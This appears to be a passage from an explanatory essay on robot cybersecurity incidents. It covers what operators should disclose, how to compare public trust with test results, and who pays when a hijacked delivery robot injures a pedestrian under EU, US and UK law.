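Replacing a robot's credentials creates another loophole if it also wipes the robot's record, because its trust score then rises from 0.21 or 0.47 to 0.5 without a single good act. Starting at 0.5 is reasonable after a verified clean reinstallation, because the software now running performed none of the earlier acts, good or harmful. The operator should keep the old record for investigators and reset the score only after the technical checks.

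### What to disclose and what to measure

Once it has warned those in danger, the operator should tell the public which robots were affected, when it happened and what the intruder could have made them do. It should also say what it has repaired, who checked the repair and what it still doesn't know. It should not promise that such an attack will never happen again, because nobody can establish that. An email to customers would miss nearly every pedestrian the robots pass, so the operator also needs to post notices on the robots and along their routes.

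The operator should mainly measure the robot's safety, using measures such as how many times per 1,000 crossings it comes too close to someone, what share of test stops fail, and how long reported flaws stay open. These measures can get worse while customer satisfaction improves, and the operator should then act on the safety figures.

Researchers still need to measure whether people's trust matches those results. Surveys alone are not enough, since what people say can differ from what they do. Lim, Xu and Rajivan studied 40 drivers in a simulator to test whether posture, foot movement and use of the controls reflect trust during simulated attacks. An operator of pavement robots could record how much space pedestrians leave around a robot, how often they step into the road to avoid it and how often they press its stop button. The operator would need to do this without identifying anyone.

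The operator could also ask pedestrians how many times out of 100 they would expect the robot to stop for someone who stepped in front of it, and compare the answer with tests on a closed course. If people expect 99 stops and the robot makes 90, the operator should slow the robots and warn the public, even if it loses customers. If people expect 60 and the robot makes 99, the operator can publish the results and let people watch the robots work, but it should not try to talk them out of their caution. Pedestrians who never agreed to the robots have no obligation to trust the operator, and the robots should leave them enough room to keep their distance without stepping off the kerb.

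## Who must prevent the harm and who pays for it

Suppose an intruder takes over a delivery robot, removes its speed limit and drives it into a woman at 6 m/s. Her hip breaks and she cannot work for six months. The intruder got in through a radio module whose supplier had put the same key in every unit, a mistake like the one behind UniPwn. Whether anyone pays for her lost earnings depends on whom she sues, where the collision happened and when the maker first sold the robot.

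### Four possible defendants

The table assumes an EU country and a robot sold under the product liability rules that begin on 9 December 2026.

| Defendant | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | This person made the robot hit her | Nobody may find them, or they may have no money |
| Operator | It did not take reasonable care, and she was hurt as a result | She has to find out what it knew and did |
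| Maker | The robot was defective, and the defect caused her injury | She cannot inspect the software |
| Supplier of the radio module | The module was defective and made the robot defective | The supplier may blame the maker's design or instructions |

Although the attacker is the most obviously responsible party, suing them is usually the least useful option. State immunity may also block the claim if the attacker works for a foreign government.

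The claim against the operator normally falls under national negligence law. The claimant's best evidence would be that the operator ignored an alarm or failed to fix a reported flaw. An operator that took every reasonable precaution would probably owe her nothing. However, an operator counts as a maker if it builds robots for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's robots and then puts them into service. Fitting a much faster motor might count as a substantial modification.

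She doesn't have to show that the maker or the supplier was careless. She can claim the full amount from either, and they can argue afterwards about how to divide it. If the maker is outside the EU, as Unitree is, she can also claim from the company that imported the robot.

### When an attack is foreseeable

In the United States, much more depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the attack. Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019) worked through several hypothetical attacks in *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief from the research institute RAND. In one, a hacker steers an officer's car into a military jet, and in another, hackers change traffic signals to cause crashes. They concluded that existing US law could probably handle most claims from small and medium-sized attacks.

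US courts can hold a company liable for harm that a criminal caused if the crime was foreseeable and the company should have guarded against it. According to Winkelman and colleagues, both negligence and strict product liability involve weighing how foreseeable an attack was against the cost of a less vulnerable design. The American judge Learned Hand put a similar test into symbols in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

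$$B < pL$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the chance of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose independent limiters would cost $60 per robot, or $30,000 for the fleet, and would prevent $1 million of injuries in an attack. The maker should have fitted them if the chance of such an attack during the robots' lifetime was above 3%.

Nobody can measure that chance, so known flaws matter a great deal in court. Winkelman and colleagues expect liability to depend largely on whether anyone knew that attackers had already exploited the weakness. Before any report, the robot's maker could say it had no reason to expect this attack, but that argument is weak because sharing one key across every unit is a familiar mistake. If a researcher reported the key in March and the maker did nothing, it could hardly call an attack in June unforeseeable. Refusing to accept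 reports, as Hypershell does, is unlikely to help, because a court can also consider what a reasonable maker would have known.

Owners can also be liable, for example if they reject an important security update and a hacker then takes control through the flaw it would have fixed. The woman would have to show that the update was available, that it would have stopped this attack, and that the owner had no good reason to wait. Spending two days testing the update on five robots is a good reason to wait, but avoiding interruptions to deliveries doesn't justify leaving it uninstalled for six months.

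The RAND analysis of road vehicles is a prediction from general principles. It is more convincing about which questions a court would ask than about how a jury would answer them.

### Defective because someone can hack it

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), bases liability on whether the robot was defective rather than on the maker's conduct. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter that the woman never bought or used the robot.

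Under Article 13 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a maker liable for a defect owes an injured pedestrian the same compensation even if an attacker also contributed to the harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, for instance by neglecting to install an update, but a pedestrian is not responsible for updating the system.

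She still has to prove the defect and its link to her injury. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the robot was defective if any of these is true:

- The maker does not disclose the evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

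Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely for a court to presume it. The maker can try to rebut each presumption. According to the preamble, leaving out logging equipment that the law requires counts as breaking a safety rule, so a maker can't gain by selling a robot that records nothing.

Makers can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software under their control or the lack of an update needed for safety. The preamble excuses the maker where the owner did not install an update the maker had supplied. That exception seems unlikely to help the maker here, because the shared key was in the robot when it was sold. On a plain reading, the operator's refusal of a later fix is an omission by a third party, and the maker still owes the full amount.

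The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a correction in May 2026. If the maker sold this robot in 2025, the older directive of 1985 would apply even to a collision in 2030. The older directive is less clear about whether software counts as a product. Under the new directive, her right to claim generally ends ten years after the robot went on sale, even if an attacker takes longer than that to find the flaw.

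### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Compensation comes too late to save a hip. Three other sets of rules require makers to prevent attacks or limit their effects.

| Rules | Start date in the EU | Main duty | Do they cover the delivery robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Protect safety functions from tampering | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Report exploited flaws and supply security updates | Yes |
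| UN Regulation No. 155 | July 2024 for all new cars | Manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life | No |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires a machine's control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record any intervention in its software. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after someone gives the stop command. These requirements protect any "exposed person" in the danger zone, including passers-by.

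The delivery robot's software speed limit would probably break these rules, and the woman could use the breach to support her claim. She may find it harder to get the logs. Makers have to keep some records of software changes for five years, but only to show a national authority that the machine complies. A maker might argue that this rule doesn't entitle her to see the records, and she would have to rely on the court's power to order disclosure.

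The regulation excludes approved motor vehicles and machines specially designed for military or police use. It might therefore cover a Vision 60 bought by a security company, but it would not cover a version built specially for an army.

A 2026 European Union amendment removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. It came into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

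Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this could leave workers without AI-specific safeguards until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record of why. Their worry that the transferred rules may be weaker is reasonable. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so keeping machinery under those requirements would not have brought the safeguards any sooner. The duties on tampering and malicious attacks apply from January 2027 whether or not a machine uses AI.

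The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. It must also handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

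A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so a researcher's private report of a flaw that nobody has yet abused does not start the 24-hour reporting deadline. The wider duties should help close this gap, because makers will need a process for handling outside reports. Hypershell would have to accept such reports if it wanted to put new products on the EU market after those duties begin.

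The Act's warning rule also leaves out bystanders. Makers must tell affected users about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, but they have no duty to tell the people who pass those users' robots, which leaves operators to warn pedestrians.

Cars have separate rules under UN Regulation No. 155. Before authorities will approve its vehicles, a maker needs a certificate for the way it manages cybersecurity, valid for up to three years. The maker must also monitor attacks and report on them at least once a year. Makers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet these requirements. The UN regulation gives an injured person no right to compensation, but a maker's violation of it could help them prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

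### The United States and the United Kingdom

The woman's claim would be less predictable in the United States, where product liability is mostly state law. Many states test a design by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which makes "strict" liability resemble negligence. She might obtain more of the maker's internal emails through US pre-trial procedure than an EU court would order the maker to disclose. *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) suggested that liability for crashes might move from drivers to makers, but Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* argued that carmakers should not be liable for automation equipment that someone else fits later.

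Federal regulators can order recalls of unsafe cars, but for cybersecurity they have relied on guidance rather than a rule like Regulation No. 155. People who own a hackable product but suffer no injury may have no case. After the 2015 Jeep demonstration, owners sued Fiat Chrysler, saying they had paid too much for vulnerable vehicles. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that they had not produced enough evidence of a financial loss to bring the case.

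The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is still in force, resembles the EU's old directive. Under the Act, the woman would not have to prove negligence, but it does not clearly cover software supplied separately from a machine. A maker can also avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and the Act makes no exception for missing updates. The maker could not use this defence for the shared key, which was there from the start, but might be able to use it for a flaw introduced by a later update.

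For self-driving cars, Britain protects bystanders better. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then pursue whoever was responsible. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the policy can exclude the owner's own injuries but not a pedestrian's. However, the Act covers only vehicles the government recognises as self-driving, which probably excludes a pavement robot. It also applies only when no individual is controlling the car, so an insurer might argue that it does not cover a car steered by a hacker.

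British law has banned universal default passwords in most connected consumer products since April 2024, and makers must state how long they will supply security updates, though that period may be short. Great Britain's 2008 machinery rules do not explicitly require machines to withstand malicious attacks. Northern Ireland is different because the Windsor Framework, its trade arrangement with the EU, lists the Machinery Regulation, as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains.

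### When a software agent causes only financial or reputational loss

The new directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. But it provides compensation only for certain kinds of damage, which don't include most of the harm hijacked agents cause. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss and breaches of privacy.

| What a defective agent does to an outsider | Product Liability Directive | More promising claim |
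|---|---|---|
| Deletes a neighbour's family photos | Covered | |
| Deletes a supplier's order records | Not covered | Contract or negligence |
| Sends a café owner's phone number to a stranger | Not covered | Data protection law |
| Makes a seller pay $175 too much in a refund | Not covered | The contract with the marketplace |
| Falsely accuses a cup supplier | Not covered | Defamation |
| Sends a false police tip that leaves the person named in it with a diagnosed psychological illness | Possibly covered | Defamation or negligence |

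A neighbour can claim for lost photos only if restoring them costs them money, so there is no claim if a free backup exists. A diagnosed psychological illness counts as personal injury, but distress alone does not.

The claims in the right-hand column are often harder to win. Courts in Britain and the United States usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides had some special relationship, and an outsider has no such relationship with the owner of an agent they've never heard of. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI. EU data protection law is the strongest alternative because it allows compensation for non-financial harm, but it protects only personal data.

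The Machinery Regulation and Regulation No. 155 do not apply to an agent that runs no machine. The Cyber Resilience Act covers agents sold as downloadable software, whatever kind of loss they cause, but may not cover a service that runs entirely online. The Act's definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include prompt injection, but a maker could fix the weakness, report it on time and still owe the falsely accused supplier nothing.

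### Whether makers should pay without fault

The main argument for strict liability is that the maker, unlike the pedestrian, can prevent the injury. It can choose a slower motor or fit an independent limiter. Having to pay for the injuries it doesn't prevent gives it a reason to take these measures without waiting for a court order.

The maker can also spread the cost. If 10,000 robots cause £1 million of injuries a year through hacking, the maker can add £100 a year to the price of each robot. Without compensation, a few injured people would bear the whole £1 million. Strict liability also means that victims don't have to prove an attack was foreseeable. A compensation fund could share the risk too, so the EU goes too far when it calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing technological risk fairly, in the preamble to its Product Liability Directive.

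Opponents reply that some attackers are states. A small robot company cannot keep out an intelligence service however much it spends, so making it pay would add little security. The £100 figure is also based on the assumption that injuries occur at a low, steady rate, whereas one attack could injure hundreds of people at once and bankrupt the maker before it paid most of them. Winkelman and colleagues warn that some large attacks may be uninsurable. They suggest that governments consider backing insurers, as the United States did for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

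The argument about states is strong if the maker must prevent every intrusion, but weaker if it must prevent serious injury. A state might well take over the robot's computer, but it could not use the network to change a gearbox that limits the robot to walking pace. It is fair to make the maker pay for the extra harm a collision causes at 6 m/s rather than 1.5 m/s, whoever the attacker was.

Opponents also point out that makers lose control of old units because owners skip updates, resell machines and replace parts. The EU partly answers this objection with the ten-year limit and the exception for updates that owners do not install. But as long as a maker can supply updates, it keeps "control", and with it some liability for missing updates. That might tempt a maker to shut down its update service as soon as the support period ends, leaving the oldest robots unable to receive urgent fixes.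 Regulators could reduce the temptation by requiring makers to disable remote control or permanently cap the robots' speed before ending support.

For bystanders, the case for strict liability is stronger than the case against it. An owner can compare products, buy insurance and install updates, so leaving part of the risk with owners makes some sense, but a pedestrian can do none of these things about a stranger's robot. There is no good evidence yet on which rule would lead to fewer injuries, and compensating the victims of a very large attack would require public money or a shared fund under either rule.

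### When nobody finds the attacker

Under a negligence rule, the woman may lose because nobody knows how the intruder got in. She has to identify something the maker or operator should have done differently, and the maker can suggest that the attack was so sophisticated that no reasonable company would have stopped it. If the logs are missing, she may not even be able to show that there was an attack.

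Under the new EU directive, she doesn't need to know whether anyone hacked the robot, or who did. A pavement robot hitting someone at four times its normal speed would probably count as an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect unless the maker proved otherwise. She would still lose if the maker proved that the robot was as safe as the public could expect, or that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the flaw. EU countries can remove the second defence. A stricter rule requiring makers to pay for every injury a hacked robot caused would compensate her in both cases.

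Those who oppose strict liability can still support paying her from a fund. EU countries may, but need not, set one up for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone liable. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund jointly, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Robot operators could pay into a similar scheme according to the size of their fleets. Without one, she might turn to Britain's compensation scheme for victims of violent crime. That scheme doesn't require a conviction, but it does require evidence of a violent crime, and her broken hip may be the only evidence if the robot kept no logs.
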